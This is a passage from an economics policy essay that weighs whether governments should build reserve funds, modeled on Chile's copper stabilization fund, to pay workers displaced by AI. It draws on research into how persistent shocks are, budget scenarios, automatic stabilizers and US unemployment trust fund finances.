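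The same arithmetic applies to displaced workers, who have to adjust their own spending. If their earnings will recover, a fund can support them until then. If not, continued payments are a permanent transfer and need a permanent source of money.

### How long losses have lasted

The evidence on persistence is not clear even for copper. Cashin, Liang and McDermott (2000), in *How Persistent Are Shocks to World Commodity Prices?*, used monthly prices from 1957 to 1998. They estimated that a shock to the copper price takes 81 months to lose half its force and that about 90 percent of it remains after a year. With ρ at 0.9, the lasting cut is 23 percent. The usual statistical method, which tends to understate persistence, gives a ρ of 0.76 and a cut of 11 percent. Their range of uncertainty for the 81 months runs from just under two years to infinity, so four decades of data are consistent with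 a cut of anything from 9 to 100 percent. (Chile's copper panel seems to hold the middle view, since in 2026 it raised the reference price by about 60 percent of the gap between the current price and the old reference price, roughly what a ρ of 0.9 implies for a ten-year average.)

*Do Commodity Price Shocks Last Too Long for Stabilization Schemes to Work?* (1999), by the same three economists, concluded that for many commodities they do. The paper assumed that a scheme could afford shocks with a half-life of up to five years, a cutoff the economists called arbitrary and generous. Of 44 commodities, 17 had longer-lived shocks than that and another 10 had permanent ones. The international cocoa agreement, which bought up cocoa when prices were low, ran out of money in 1988, and Australia's wool scheme collapsed in 1992. Tin fits the argument less well, because the tin agreement failed in 1985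 even though, by the 2000 estimates, a shock to the tin price loses half its force in 3 to 13 months, depending on the method.

These schemes mostly tried to hold up a price by buying or withholding goods, which is riskier than holding financial assets and spending them. Their failures do not show that Chile's fund was a mistake, and there is evidence that exporters face temporary swings a fund could smooth. In the World Bank's *Persistence of commodity shocks*, John Baffes attributed about 45 percent of the variation in metal prices over fifty years to permanent shocks, 27 percent to cycles of 8 to 20 years, and 24 percent to business cycles of 2 to 8 years. Fernández, Schmitt-Grohé and Uribe (2020) found that world shocks that move commodity prices and interest rates account for more than half the variation in countries' output growth. More than two-thirds of that effect came from temporary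 shocks.

The best-known evidence on how job loss affects workers' earnings comes from Pennsylvania in the 1980s. In *Long-term earnings losses of high-seniority displaced workers*, Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1993) used the earnings reports that employers file for tax purposes. They compared people who kept their jobs throughout with people who had been with the same employer since at least 1974 and left between 1980 and 1986, when the firm had shrunk by 30 percent or more. The difference in earnings growth between the two groups measures the earnings lost to displacement.

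Workers who lost their jobs at the end of 1981 had earned an average of $21,868 a year in the late 1970s, in 1987 dollars. Their earnings loss was $6,275 in 1982 and still $5,203 in 1986. It shrank by less than 5 percent a year, which gives a ρ of about 0.95 and a lasting cut of 40 percent. This probably overstates the recovery, because most of it came in the first few quarters and the gap then stayed roughly constant. In the full sample, workers were still losing about 25 percent of their former earnings five years after leaving their jobs.

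The study left out about a quarter of the long-serving workers who lost jobs because they never again appeared in the state's wage records. Some had moved away or become self-employed, but others were probably out of work. Counting them all as having no earnings would have raised the estimated loss by about 15 percentage points. But workers with this much seniority had the most to lose, and they were only about 18 percent of those displaced nationally. The study also doesn't cover people like the graduates who were never hired, the group with the strongest evidence of an AI effect so far.

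Job losses caused by new technology may lower workers' earnings for longer than other job losses do. In *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss*, Braxton and Taska (2023) used online job advertisements to measure how the skills employers ask for changed in each occupation. They attribute 45 percent of the fall in earnings after a job loss to technological change. New openings in a worker's old occupation require skills she lacks, so she moves to a lower-paid occupation that still uses her skills. A bookkeeper who loses her job this way may find work within months but never earn her old salary again.

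A telephone company's switchboard operators faced similar job losses a century ago, when mechanical switches replaced them. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) cites research by Feigenbaum and Gross, which found that ten years later the operators tended to be in lower-paid occupations or to have stopped working.

Employment in an area can recover after a shock even if the workers who lost their jobs don't find new ones. Growth in imports from China cost the United States about 1.5 to 2 million manufacturing jobs between 2000 and 2007, according to work by Autor, Dorn and Hanson that Dynan and colleagues summarize. The areas most exposed to those imports generally regained their employment in later years, but almost all of the rebound came from new people entering the local workforce. A government that looked only at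 local employment would have concluded that the shock was temporary, with a ρ well below 1, when ρ was close to 1 for the people who had worked in the factories.

### Whether it is worth paying for time

If many of these losses are permanent, a fund can only delay the adjustment, though the delay may still be quite valuable. Anthropic describes the aim of its whole policy framework as buying time for workers, firms and governments to adapt.

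Delaying spending cuts costs less than it might seem. If a fund fully covers a permanent loss of $10 billion a year for five years, at 3 percent interest it ends up about $55 billion smaller than it would have been, and the government has about $1.6 billion a year less to spend from then on. The government has to cut $11.6 billion a year after five years, instead of $10 billion a year at once. After ten years of delay, the cut would be $13.4 billion a year. A government might reasonably accept the larger cut if the five years let people retire on schedule or finish a training course.

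Economic theory also gives some support to gradual adjustment. The economist Christopher Carroll points out that spending must eventually adjust in full to a permanent change in income, but that impatient people who also face temporary shocks do best to adjust only partly at first. They aim to hold savings in proportion to their normal income, so when that income falls permanently, they have more saved than they need and can spend the excess while they cut back. A country can do the same if its fund is larger than it now needs, but an AI fund would hardly be too large in the middle of a wave of layoffs.

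A government that can't tell in the first year whether ρ is 0.5 or 1 may be able to tell by the third.

There are three objections. First, if the loss is still growing, as in the example that settles at $20 billion, the money runs out when the need is greatest. Second, the Pennsylvania workers' recovery had mostly stopped within a few quarters, so time alone did little for them. Third, some measures that suit a temporary shock could do harm in a lasting one. Anthropic warns of this in its own proposals, because measures that tie income more closely to employment would make it harder to loosen that tie later. It expects to phase some of them out if displacement turns out to be severe and permanent.

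The case for payments that give people time to adjust is strongest when jobs disappear quickly, so that a few years make a difference, and when the payments have an end date announced from the start. The need for time is a weak reason to keep supporting a shrinking occupation at its old size.

### Workers lose first, and output may rise

When copper prices fall, Chile's treasury loses revenue at once, and its stabilization fund replaces it. Mines may also lay people off, but the fund exists to protect the budget. When AI takes over an office job, the worker loses income first. The treasury loses the tax on her salary and may have to pay her benefits, but it also collects tax on her former employer's higher profits, so its total revenue may rise.

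A trigger copied from Chile's rule would therefore fail, because payments tied to a fall in public revenue might never begin, even if many people lost their jobs. An AI fund has to pay people rather than replace missing revenue, so it is closer to an insurance scheme than to the Chilean model.

The number of people a stabilization fund would need to pay depends on how demand responds when AI makes goods and services cheaper. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates AI systems competing with people for jobs at firms that can grow or shrink. Unemployment rises by 7.2 percentage points if a 1 percent fall in price raises sales by 1.5 percent, but by only 0.7 points if it raises sales by 4 percent, because firms then create new positions for the AI systems instead of replacing people. AI ends up doing about a third of the work in both cases. Even in the first case, reduced hiring accounts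 for more of the lost jobs than dismissals do (13 workers per simulation, compared with 8.6). The sales response is an assumption of the model, and in a real economy it would vary by product.

Dynan and colleagues estimated how four such scenarios would affect the federal budget. They started from the Congressional Budget Office's (CBO) long-term projections and added to the growth of total factor productivity, which is the output an economy gets from a given amount of labor and capital. They presented the scenarios as illustrations and declined to say how likely each one is.

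| Scenario | Extra productivity growth a year | Fewer people in work | Who receives the extra income | GDP after 30 years | Federal debt after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Everyone gains | 0.5 points | None | Everyone, in proportion to income | 16 percent higher | 39 points lower |
| 2. Inequality rises | 0.5 points | None | The top fifth of earners | 16 percent higher | 49 points lower |
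| 3. Jobs go and new ones appear | 0.5 points | 2 percent | The top fifth | 16 percent higher | 49 points lower |
| 4. Capital wins | 1 point | 6 percent | Owners of capital in the top fifth | 35 percent higher | 49 points lower |

The last column compares debt as a share of GDP with the CBO's projection, which rises from 101 percent in 2026 to 175 percent in 2056. In the scenarios, debt still grows, but to 126 or 136 percent.

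In the third scenario, unemployment rises by one percentage point and labor force participation falls by one point over the first decade, leaving about 3 million more people out of work at any given time. In the fourth, unemployment rises by two points and participation falls by four over three decades. Both changes are gradual, adding about 300,000 people without jobs each year in a labor force of 170 million. Dynan and colleagues note that faster change would be more disruptive.

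### Why federal debt can fall while workers lose

Debt as a share of GDP depends on total output, total spending and total revenue. The number of people who share in the growth affects this ratio only through the taxes they pay and the benefits they claim.

In the first scenario, 30 of the 39 points come from spending that grows more slowly than the economy. Social Security raises the benefits of people already retired in line with prices, not wages, so when wages grow faster, those benefits shrink relative to GDP. The projections also assume that Congress lets spending on defense, transportation and research lag behind the economy for about a decade. Existing debt also shrinks relative to a larger GDP, which accounts for 7 points after allowing for higher interest rates. Revenue grows slightly faster than GDP, which accounts for the other 2.

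In the second scenario, all the extra income goes to the top fifth of households, and the budget improves further even though the other four-fifths gain nothing. Federal taxes take an average of 25.9 percent of income from the top fifth and 20.6 percent from households as a whole, which accounts for most of the difference between 39 and 49 points.

Much of this improvement would vanish if Congress kept most spending outside the large retirement and health programs roughly stable as a share of GDP, as Dynan and colleagues point out it has done for decades. The third scenario reuses the second's debt path. It leaves out the extra benefits that jobless people would claim and assumes that those still in work make up for the missing labor. The lower debt figures suggest that money to help displaced workers may exist, but they are not evidence that the government could ignore these workers at no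 cost, because none of the scenarios includes the cost of new help for them.

The fourth scenario has twice the extra productivity growth of the second but the same reduction in debt, because the government taxes capital lightly. Dynan and colleagues arrived at a rate for income from capital in four steps:

- The tax on a new investment that only just covers its cost of funding is about 10 percent, mainly because of generous write-offs for equipment.
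- The tax on other profits is about 28 percent. Companies pay 21 percent, and shareholders then pay an effective 9 percent on what remains, since they can delay tax on gains or avoid it at death.
- If half of the income from AI falls into each group, the average is 19 percent.
- An allowance for tax evasion brings it down to 15 percent.

The government collects about $26 of every extra $100 that goes to the top fifth when the money comes from the usual mix of wages and capital, but $15 when it all comes from capital. At the higher rate, the fourth scenario would lower debt by 94 points instead of 49, leaving it below its present level. The shift from labor to capital therefore costs the government 45 percent of a year's GDP by the end of the period.

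Anthropic argues that the tax system would capture a shrinking share of a growing economy if income moved from labor to capital. How much revenue the government would lose depends partly on who loses work. Dynan and colleagues note that low-paid workers may pay an income tax rate no higher than the 15 percent rate on capital, so the treasury would lose little when their wages turned into profits. It would lose much more if lawyers or programmers were displaced.

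The fourth scenario also gives a rough idea of what a fund could do if the job losses came suddenly. If the 6 percent of workers, about 10 million people, lost their jobs in one year instead of thirty, paying each of them $20,000 a year would cost about two-thirds of 1 percent of GDP. Output in the scenario rises by about 0.9 percent a year in the first decade, so a 15 percent tax on the added output would increase annual revenue by about 0.13 percent of GDP each year. That extra revenue would take about five years to match the annual cost of the payments.

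In this example the workers' loss is permanent, so a fund could never replace their wages, but it could cover the treasury's shortfall, which is temporary. The calculation is optimistic because it leaves out the taxes that the 10 million used to pay, and assumes that output keeps growing without them and that they receive all of the new revenue. Still, a stabilization fund is suited to paying for support until growth, or new taxes on it, can cover the cost.

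### If the owners of AI do not spend what they earn

All four scenarios assume that someone buys what the economy produces. The opposing view is that job losses could cause a recession by reducing spending. The shock would then look much more like those that stabilization funds and automatic stabilizers were designed for.

Suppose $100 billion a year moves from office workers, who spend 95 cents of each dollar, to shareholders, who spend 60 cents. Consumer spending falls by $35 billion. Unless something replaces it, shops and restaurants lose business and lay off staff whose jobs AI could not do. Those workers then spend less too, and output falls even though the economy can produce more than before. Dynan and colleagues raise this risk in their fourth scenario, because the people who gain in it tend to save a large share of their income. They warn that demand could persistently fall short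 of supply, not only in recessions, but they do not work out the consequences.

*In the Shadow of Smith's Invisible Hand* (Occhipinti, Hynes and colleagues, 2024) models such a spiral with Australian data. It tracks how unemployment and underemployment respond as firms use more capital per worker, and how household income and spending respond in turn. Capital per worker in Australia grew by 1.8 percent a year from 1995 to 2023. In the model, if AI raises that rate to 7 percent, the number of people who are unemployed or short of hours is roughly double the baseline by 2050, and consumption per person is 21 percent lower. If the rate rises only to 4 percent, consumption is 7 percent lower, with an uncertainty range that just reaches zero.

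The model makes a spiral look more likely than it is. Even its baseline has income per person falling until 2050, although Australians became much richer while capital per worker grew at the same 1.8 percent rate. Investment income enters only through a fixed scaling factor, so rising profits from AI never add to spending. The model also leaves out government and central bank responses.

A central bank would normally respond to weak demand by cutting interest rates, and the profits that shareholders save may pay for new investment. Dynan and colleagues mention that an AI boom might sustain investment in computing and energy, which would push interest rates up. Weak demand would not be a problem while that investment lasted. The danger would come if it slowed after layoffs had started and interest rates were already close to zero.

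If office workers who lost their jobs to AI spent less, and shop assistants lost their jobs as a result, payments to displaced workers would both replace income and support demand, because people who have lost their income spend most of what they receive. Part of the unemployment would also be temporary, since the shop assistants could return to work when spending recovered, even if the office workers could not return to their old jobs. A fund would suit the shop assistants well, but it would suit the office workers only as temporary support. If demand stayed weak permanently because income kept flowing to people who saved it, the economy would need a continuing transfer that no reserve could finance.

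### No price and no track record

Unlike a fall in commodity prices, job losses from AI can't be read from a market price. Researchers have to estimate how many jobs have been lost to AI by comparing occupations, and the estimates are too imprecise to detect losses large enough to matter.

Several studies have found no clear effect of generative AI on employment in exposed occupations. In *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, Meng and Chen (2026) tested whether those studies could have detected an effect if employers had turned every saved hour into a job cut. The two comparisons they re-ran with US household survey data could not have. Between late 2024 and mid-2026, employed Americans aged 18 to 64 spent 4.1 to 6.3 percent of their working hours using generative AI and reported that it saved them 1.4 to 2.2 percent of their hours. Cutting jobs in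 full proportion to the time saved would have reduced employment by 0.36 for each unit of AI time, but one comparison could rule out only effects larger than 0.39.

In a workforce of 160 million, 1.4 to 2.2 percent of hours is equivalent to 2 to 3.5 million jobs. Nothing suggests that employers have cut that many, and the calculation depends on assumptions about how AI use varies between occupations. But a government that waited for these surveys to show a clear loss might miss one of that size.

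Officials also have no past cycles of AI job losses to plan from. A copper exporter can estimate how large a fund would have covered most of the price falls since 1960, and the World Bank counts three long price cycles for base metals since 1970. Even with that record, estimates of how long a copper shock lasts vary enormously. For AI, the only parallels are the job losses among Pennsylvania factory workers, telephone operators and workers in areas that competed with Chinese imports. Those losses were confined to particular industries or places, whereas AI may affect many occupations across the country at once. That wider spread could at least spare individual towns from collapse. A fund's designers would have to choose among scenarios whose probabilities nobody can estimate.

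Copper can lose most of its value within months, as it did in late 2008, and government revenue falls almost immediately. The China shock removed some 200,000 to 300,000 manufacturing jobs a year, about the same pace as the net losses in the scenarios of Dynan and colleagues. In the scenario where one in five white-collar jobs disappears in four years, the loss would be 1.6 million jobs a year. That figure includes jobs whose holders find other work, so the real difference in speed is less than fivefold, but still large.

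At the faster pace, a fund would have to start paying before anyone had measured the loss properly. In a later analysis by Brynjolfsson and his coauthors, cited by Meng and Chen, the fall in young workers' employment in occupations exposed to AI became statistically detectable only in 2024, more than a year after ChatGPT came out.

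## Whether to save in advance or borrow when the shock comes

A government can pay displaced workers quickly without having saved anything. It can promise the payments in law and borrow the money when people claim them. A stabilization fund makes sense only if saving first works better than that, and the case for it rests on four premises:

- A large and sudden loss of jobs is likely enough to prepare for.
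- Borrowing will be slow or costly when the loss comes.
- The saved money will still be there.
- The protection is worth what it costs to hold the money.

Some governments can borrow far more easily than others, so the argument for saving in advance can be sound for Chile or Ohio but weak for the US federal government.

### How governments pay without a fund

Every rich country already has an alternative to a fund in its automatic stabilizers. When tax receipts fall and benefit claims rise in a slump, the deficit grows, and the treasury sells bonds to cover it. This requires no vote and no money saved in advance. In a boom, the same rules shrink the deficit.

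The Congressional Budget Office's *Effects of Automatic Stabilizers on the Federal Budget* put the average cost of automatic stabilizers at 0.4 percent of GDP a year from 1974 to 2023, most of it due to seven recessions. The federal government borrowed in booms as well as slumps over those years, and its deficits averaged 3.6 percent of GDP, so the stabilizers explain only about a ninth of them.

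*Automatic stabilizers and economic crisis* (Dolls, Fuest and Peichl, 2012) estimates that when unemployment rises, taxes and benefits replace $34 of every $100 of income that households lose in the US, and $47 in the European Union.

Replacing income is not the same as steadying the economy, and the best-known attempt to measure the second effect gave a surprising answer. McKay and Reis (2015), in *The role of automatic stabilizers in the U.S. business cycle*, built a model of the US economy with rich and poor households, prices that adjust slowly, and the main federal and state taxes and benefits. They then cut the stabilizers back and measured how much more the economy swung. The model allows for four channels:

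- *Disposable income.* People who keep more of their income in a slump keep spending.
- *Incentives.* Tax rates that rise with income discourage work in booms and encourage it in slumps.
- *Redistribution.* Money moves to people who spend more of it, and the better-off work longer to make up for the tax.
- *Social insurance.* People with a safety net save less for emergencies, so they have less to fall back on when a slump comes.

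The table shows the percentage change in each measure's variance, or how widely it swings around its average. A positive number means the stabilizer had been reducing those swings.

| What McKay and Reis changed | Output | Hours worked | Consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut unemployment and poverty benefits by 80 percent | +6.0 | +9.4 | −1.3 |
| Replaced the progressive income tax with a flat tax | +0.2 | −1.5 | −6.7 |
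| Cut all the stabilizers together | −2.3 | −3.0 | +12.3 |
| Cut them all, with a central bank that barely reacts to inflation | +14.4 | +8.9 | +0.2 |

In normal conditions, the full set of automatic stabilizers does almost nothing to steady output, mainly because the central bank already steadies it. Supporting disposable income, the mechanism most politicians have in mind, has a negligible effect. Benefits help, but largely because better-off people work longer hours to pay for them. That would be little use in an AI shock, when employers want fewer hours of human work.

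The stabilizers matter more when interest rates are stuck near zero. McKay and Reis simulated a recession under those conditions, with job losses close to those of 2008–09. Consumption fell by 6 percent with the stabilizers and by about 8 percent without them. Among poorer households, it fell by nearly 10 percent with them and by 15 percent without them.

Most of the value of these programs in the model comes from insurance and redistribution, whatever the state of the business cycle. Cutting them lowers the welfare of the poorer group of households by the equivalent of 15 percent of their consumption on average. The case for paying displaced workers therefore doesn't depend on smoothing GDP. However, the model's unemployment rate follows a fixed process, so benefits can't save jobs by supporting demand or keep anyone out of work for longer. In a later paper, whose abstract appears in Equitable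 Growth's *Must-Read*, the same economists found that taking stabilization into account raises the best level of unemployment benefits by 13 percentage points of former pay.

McKay and Reis also tested ways of paying for the stabilizers. When the government held its purchases steady and taxed the better-off by a fixed amount, the timing of the taxes made almost no difference. When it raised tax rates to pay down the debt, the stabilizers made the economy less stable, and removing them cut the variance of output by 12 percent. So a government gains little from having saved in advance if it can borrow and repay slowly, but a lot if it would otherwise raise tax rates while people are losing their jobs.

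### Is a shock likely enough?

Nobody can reliably estimate the probability of mass displacement, and The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* uses radiologists to show the danger of guessing. A decade ago, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton suggested that people should stop training as radiologists, but the job is now more popular than ever. A fund set up then to cover radiologists' job losses would have collected money it did not need.

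A fund need not depend on AI causing job losses, since it could pay out after any large loss of jobs. The past half-century suggests such a fund would be needed about once every seven years. It would lose much of what makes an AI fund distinctive, though, because unemployment insurance already has a reserve for job loss from any cause.

### Will borrowing be slow or costly?

Recent history suggests that the US government can borrow when the shock comes rather than save in advance. Dynan and Elmendorf (2025), in *Lessons for Automatic Fiscal Stabilizers*, estimate that the legislated response to the 2007–09 recession equaled about 11 percent of a year's output, and the response to the pandemic about 23 percent. The government could borrow cheaply both times because the Federal Reserve cut its interest rate almost to zero.

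A severe AI shock could cost much less than that. In the earlier example of 10 million people losing their jobs in one year, payments to them exceed the extra tax revenue for about five years. The gaps over those years total about 1.4 percent of GDP, or a little over $400 billion. The Congressional Budget Office projects a federal deficit of $1.9 trillion for 2026 alone.

One answer is that past slumps are a poor guide to borrowing costs, because an AI investment boom could keep interest rates high even as people lose their jobs. CRFB (2026), a budget watchdog group, projects that the government's net interest costs will rise from 3.2 percent of GDP in 2025 to 4.6 percent in 2036. Still, paying 5 percent interest instead of 3 on the $400 billion of extra debt in this example would add only $8 billion a year. The extra interest would be a burden if the shock were many times larger, but Congress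 is unlikely to build a reserve big enough to cover such a shock anyway.

The risk that Congress acts too slowly is a better argument for preparing in advance than the cost of borrowing. Congress acted within weeks in March 2020, but after the 2007–09 recession unemployment stayed above 6 percent for six years while support faded. Dynan and Elmendorf simulated both recessions, replacing the laws Congress passed with an extra stabilizer that sends households money as the unemployment rate rises. In their simulations, unemployment fell faster after 2009. After 2020, inflation rose much less, though unemployment was somewhat higher. Total borrowing over the two episodes was lower.

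They call these results suggestive, and under a different assumption about how the economy behaves near full capacity, the change would have made little difference to inflation. Their stabilizer would also have reacted to the pandemic later than Congress did. But they tested a rule for spending borrowed money, with no reserve. A law that starts payments automatically avoids the wait for Congress to act, whether or not the government has saved in advance.

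Congress and the president can also refuse to help. In July 2026 the White House vowed to cut federal benefits in the next recession unless states show that they can prevent fraud, according to Weidinger's opinion piece *Trump Takes Dramatic Step Toward Curbing Rampant Fraud in State Unemployment Programs* (2026). States that count on emergency federal money, as they did in 2020, might not get it.

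### Will the money still be there?

Chile's government drew on its fund in years that were not crises and did not refill it. The United States has longer experience setting aside money for job loss, through the state accounts of the Unemployment Trust Fund.

The state payroll tax that fills these accounts is usually higher for employers whose former workers have claimed more benefits. With minor exceptions, a state can take the money out only to pay unemployment benefits. States are supposed to build up their accounts in good years, but no federal rule sets how much an account should hold. If the account runs out, the state can borrow from the federal government, with interest.

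If a state takes too long to repay its loan, employers repay it through the federal unemployment tax. This tax is normally 6 percent of the first $7,000 of each worker's annual pay, less a credit of 5.4 percentage points, which leaves 0.6 percent, or $42 a worker. If the loan is outstanding on January 1 of two consecutive years and still unpaid on November 10 of the second year, the credit shrinks by 0.3 points, then by another 0.3 points each year the loan remains unpaid.

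After the 2007–09 recession, states were slow to clear their debts. At the end of 2013 they still owed the federal government about $21 billion, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *State Unemployment Insurance Trust Fund Solvency Report 2026* (2026), and eight states owed private lenders almost $10 billion. By 2018 the states had repaid nearly all of the federal loans. At the start of 2020, 31 states had the recommended minimum reserve, enough to pay a year of benefits at the level of an average recession.

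Then the pandemic closed workplaces. The table combines the federal loan balances with benefits and taxes from the U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Program Outlook*, in billions of dollars. Benefits and taxes are for fiscal years, and loan balances are for the end of the calendar year.

| | Regular state benefits | State tax collections | Federal loans outstanding |
|---|---|---|---|
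| 2019 | 26.9 | 34.6 | 0.1 |
| 2020 | 125.3 | 36.9 | 45.5 |
| 2021 | 61.3 | 50.4 | 39.9 |
| 2022 | 22.2 | 59.3 | 28.1 |
| 2023 | 29.2 | 41.5 | 27.0 |
| 2024 | 35.3 | 39.8 | 27.8 |
| 2025 | 38.2 | 45.4 | 21.4 |

Loans peaked at $54.7 billion in April 2021. Collections barely changed while people were losing their jobs and jumped once the recovery had begun, which is the right timing for a stabilizer. The jump looks bigger than it was because the 2021 and 2022 figures include other money that some states put in, and many states used federal pandemic grants to reduce or repay their loans. Collections were 31 percent higher in 2025 than in 2019. Over the same period, the number of covered workers rose by 6 percent and the average weekly benefit, which roughly follows pay, rose by 28 percent. Those two increases account for the whole rise in collections, so employers as a group were probably paying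 about the same share of wages as before the pandemic.

At the start of 2026, California still owed $21.43 billion of the $21.45 billion outstanding in federal unemployment loans, and its debt had fallen by only a tenth since peaking in August 2021. Its employers paid a federal rate of 1.8 percent for 2025, or $126 a worker. The rate was due to reach 2.1 percent for 2026 unless the state repaid its loan by November 10. A further penalty could have raised it to 5.9 percent, or $413 a worker, though the Labor Department has historically waived that penalty, according to Equifax's *Outlook for Potential Federal and State Unemployment Insurance Tax Rates in 2026*. Massachusetts is also still paying for the pandemic, and Massachusetts Taxpayers Foundation's *Now is the Time* (2026) reports that the state's unemployment system pays out more than it takes in.

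The rule against other uses has largely worked, in that states have not spent these accounts on roads or schools. But they have put too little money in. California last met the recommended minimum in 1990 and Colorado in 2000. At the start of 2026, only 18 of the 53 states and territories in the system met it, and 12 held less than half of it.

Some state laws cut employers' unemployment insurance taxes as the trust fund fills. WisPolitics' *State's UI Trust Fund had more than $2.1B to end 2025* (2026) reports that since 2018 Wisconsin has charged employers its lowest schedule of rates because the balance is well above the threshold for that schedule. A high balance can justify low rates, but tying rates to the balance also gives employers a reason to lobby for a low threshold.

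Federal loans also weaken the reason to save. State accounts earned roughly 3.2 percent in 2025, and federal loans charge about 3.1 percent in 2026, so saving gives a state almost no interest advantage over borrowing. Congress has also given states money that many used to pay off their debts, which helped the states that had saved least.

The Labor Department expects the combined balance of the states' unemployment funds, after subtracting loans, to grow from $57 billion in 2025 to $132 billion in 2031. The forecast assumes an unemployment rate of 3.7 percent from 2027 on and no recession. Even $132 billion is less than the $187 billion of regular benefits that states paid in fiscal 2020 and 2021, the largest test of the system so far. In those two years, federal programs for extra weeks, extra money and workers not covered by regular benefits paid out another $658 billion, which Congress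 provided during the crisis by borrowing.

### Is it worth what it costs?

As in Chile, the cost of holding a reserve is the gap between the interest on government debt and the return on safe assets. Call the yearly cost of holding a dollar *c*, the yearly chance of needing it *p*, and the gain from having it when the shock comes *b*. Saving pays if

*p × b > c*

Suppose holding a dollar in the fund costs one cent a year. If a shock comes, having that dollar might save the US government half a percentage point of interest a year for ten years, or five cents in total. Saving in advance would then be worthwhile only if the chance of a shock were above 20 percent a year.

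By contrast, a state that must balance its budget has to cut spending in a shock if it has no savings. In McKay and Reis's model, a dollar of government purchases adds about 90 cents to output. If *b* is 90 cents, saving is worthwhile when the chance of a shock is above about 1 percent a year. Seven recessions in 50 years works out to 14 percent a year. The comparison is rough, since output is not welfare and some of a state's spending benefits its neighbors, but the gap leaves a lot of room for error.

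A federal fund would also be partly an accounting device, because if it invested revenue from a new tax in Treasury bonds, the government would owe the money to itself. The real saving would be the reduction in debt held by the public, and the Treasury would borrow from the public to redeem the bonds when the shock came. If Congress responded to the smaller deficit by spending more, the extra spending would offset that saving.

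If AI raises output as much as Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner assume in their scenarios, saving in advance by taxing today's workers would take money while the country is poorer and spend it when the country is richer. Borrowing would let the people who gain from AI pay later, but it relies on taxing them then, and the federal government taxes income from capital lightly.

State governments have the clearest case for saving, at least for their general budgets. Their tax systems cushion households in a slump, but Dynan and Elmendorf cite research finding that state spending cuts more than cancel the effect. The case is weaker for unemployment benefits, because the federal government lends states money to pay them.

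Euro-area countries can run deficits, but they borrow in a currency that none of them controls. When lenders lost confidence after 2009, several governments had to raise taxes and cut benefits in the middle of a slump. In *Fiscal Consolidation and Automatic Stabilization*, Dolls, Fuest and colleagues used household data to measure the combined effect of existing stabilizers and new laws. Across the euro area, taxes and benefits absorbed 48 percent of income shocks in 2008 but only 24 percent in 2011. In some of the worst-hit countries, the effect was negative in some years, meaning government policy made households' losses larger. The later version of the paper also found that budget cuts had reduced the stabilizers' effect in several EU countries.

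These governments had generous stabilizers but could not afford to let them work. A reserve could have helped, but so could lower debt before the crisis. The European Central Bank has since promised to buy the bonds of euro-area members in trouble if they meet certain conditions, which reduces the risk of this happening again but does not remove it.

Countries that borrow in foreign currency have the strongest reason to save. Suppose a country owes dollars worth 40 percent of its GDP and its currency loses a quarter of its value in a crisis. The debt rises to 53 percent of GDP without any new borrowing, and lenders are likely to demand higher interest or leave. If the country had saved 5 percent of GDP in dollar assets, that reserve would now be worth 6.7 percent. Chile's dollar fund let it pay for its 2009 stimulus without this problem. An AI shock could be especially hard on a country that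 sells office services abroad, because it might lose export income and jobs at the same time.

### A new fund or a repaired system

Many US policy researchers who want more help for displaced workers see no need for a new instrument. The Argument's essay makes this case most directly, arguing that unemployment insurance exists in every state, covers every industry, and pays whoever loses a job, so the government doesn't have to guess which occupations AI will hit. "We don't need Trade Adjustment Assistance for coders," the essay says, referring to a federal program for workers who lost their jobs to imports. It acknowledges that unemployment insurance buckled during the pandemic and still misses many people, and calls for fixing these problems before the next shock.

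The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook*, published in October 2026, proposes higher and longer-lasting benefits for more people. It warns that a program only for job losses caused by AI would struggle to decide who is eligible and would depend on Congress to renew it. The U.S. Senate's *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (2026), a bill by Ron Wyden and three other senators, takes the same approach. The federal government would pay the full cost of extended benefits, which would be exempt from the automatic cuts that enforce budget limits. Horwitz and Moller's *AI Disruption Plan* (2026) proposes a national minimum benefit that expands automatically when layoffs spike. It would fund this benefit with higher taxes on investment income and does not propose a reserve.

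Readers of The Argument objected that regular unemployment benefits last about half a year, require people to keep applying for jobs, and exclude graduates who have never had a job. If AI permanently did most human work, a temporary benefit would not be enough. These are good objections to unemployment insurance as it stands, but the way to answer them would be to change who qualifies, which a reserve would not do.

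The argument for a separate fund is political. Money in the ordinary budget competes with other spending every year, while money in an account with its own tax and a legal limit on its use is harder to divert. The Niskanen Center, a think tank, traces a version of this view to 1966, when the economists William Haber and Merrill Murray wrote that legislators need an adequate reserve before they will enact adequate benefits. It also cites more recent work by Alex Hertel-Fernandez, who found that weak trust funds discourage states from keeping benefits in line with the economy.

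Trade Adjustment Assistance shows what happens without that protection. The program had no reserve and needed renewal by Congress, which let its authority to take new workers lapse in 2022. According to the Labor Department, spending on its benefits fell from $300 million in 2019 to $10 million in 2025. The federal government can also take back grants. Hedin (2026), in *Michigan, 13 other states suing Trump administration over termination of unemployment funding*, reports that 14 states went to court in October after the Labor Department took back several million dollars meant for improving their unemployment systems.

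Both examples support using permanent law and a dedicated tax, which unemployment insurance has had since the 1930s. They don't show that an AI fund needs to be a separate institution. The Unemployment Trust Fund already contains a federal account for extended benefits, which go to people who have used up their regular ones. By law, the account can hold up to 0.5 percent of covered wages, or about $47 billion. At the end of fiscal 2025 it held $2.3 billion and owed $8.5 billion, including $2.5 billion borrowed from another federal account after the 2007 recession. If Congress wanted a reserve against a long spell of job losses, it could start by filling that account.

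## Which measurements should start and stop payments

Federal extended unemployment benefits already have a trigger, which Congress wrote in 1970 and has repeatedly had to supplement with emergency laws. An AI fund would depend on its trigger even more, because a reserve that pays out in the wrong year may be empty when the shock comes, whereas a program that borrows can borrow again.

A good trigger starts payments early, while people still have savings and employers are still hiring. People who gain or lose from the payments can't easily manipulate it. It rarely misses a real shock or starts payments without one. It uses a statistic that is published often and revised little, and it has a clear rule for stopping. These qualities can conflict. For example, averaging a statistic over more months reduces false alarms but makes the trigger slower.

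The unemployment rate scores well on frequency and independence. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) calculates it every month from a survey of about 60,000 households and revises it only slightly. But the government shutdown in the fall of 2025 left October without an unemployment rate, and the president had fired the head of the bureau that August after a weak jobs report. A law that released billions of dollars when the rate moved by a tenth of a point would increase the pressure on the people who calculate it.

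### The Sahm indicator and Extended Benefits

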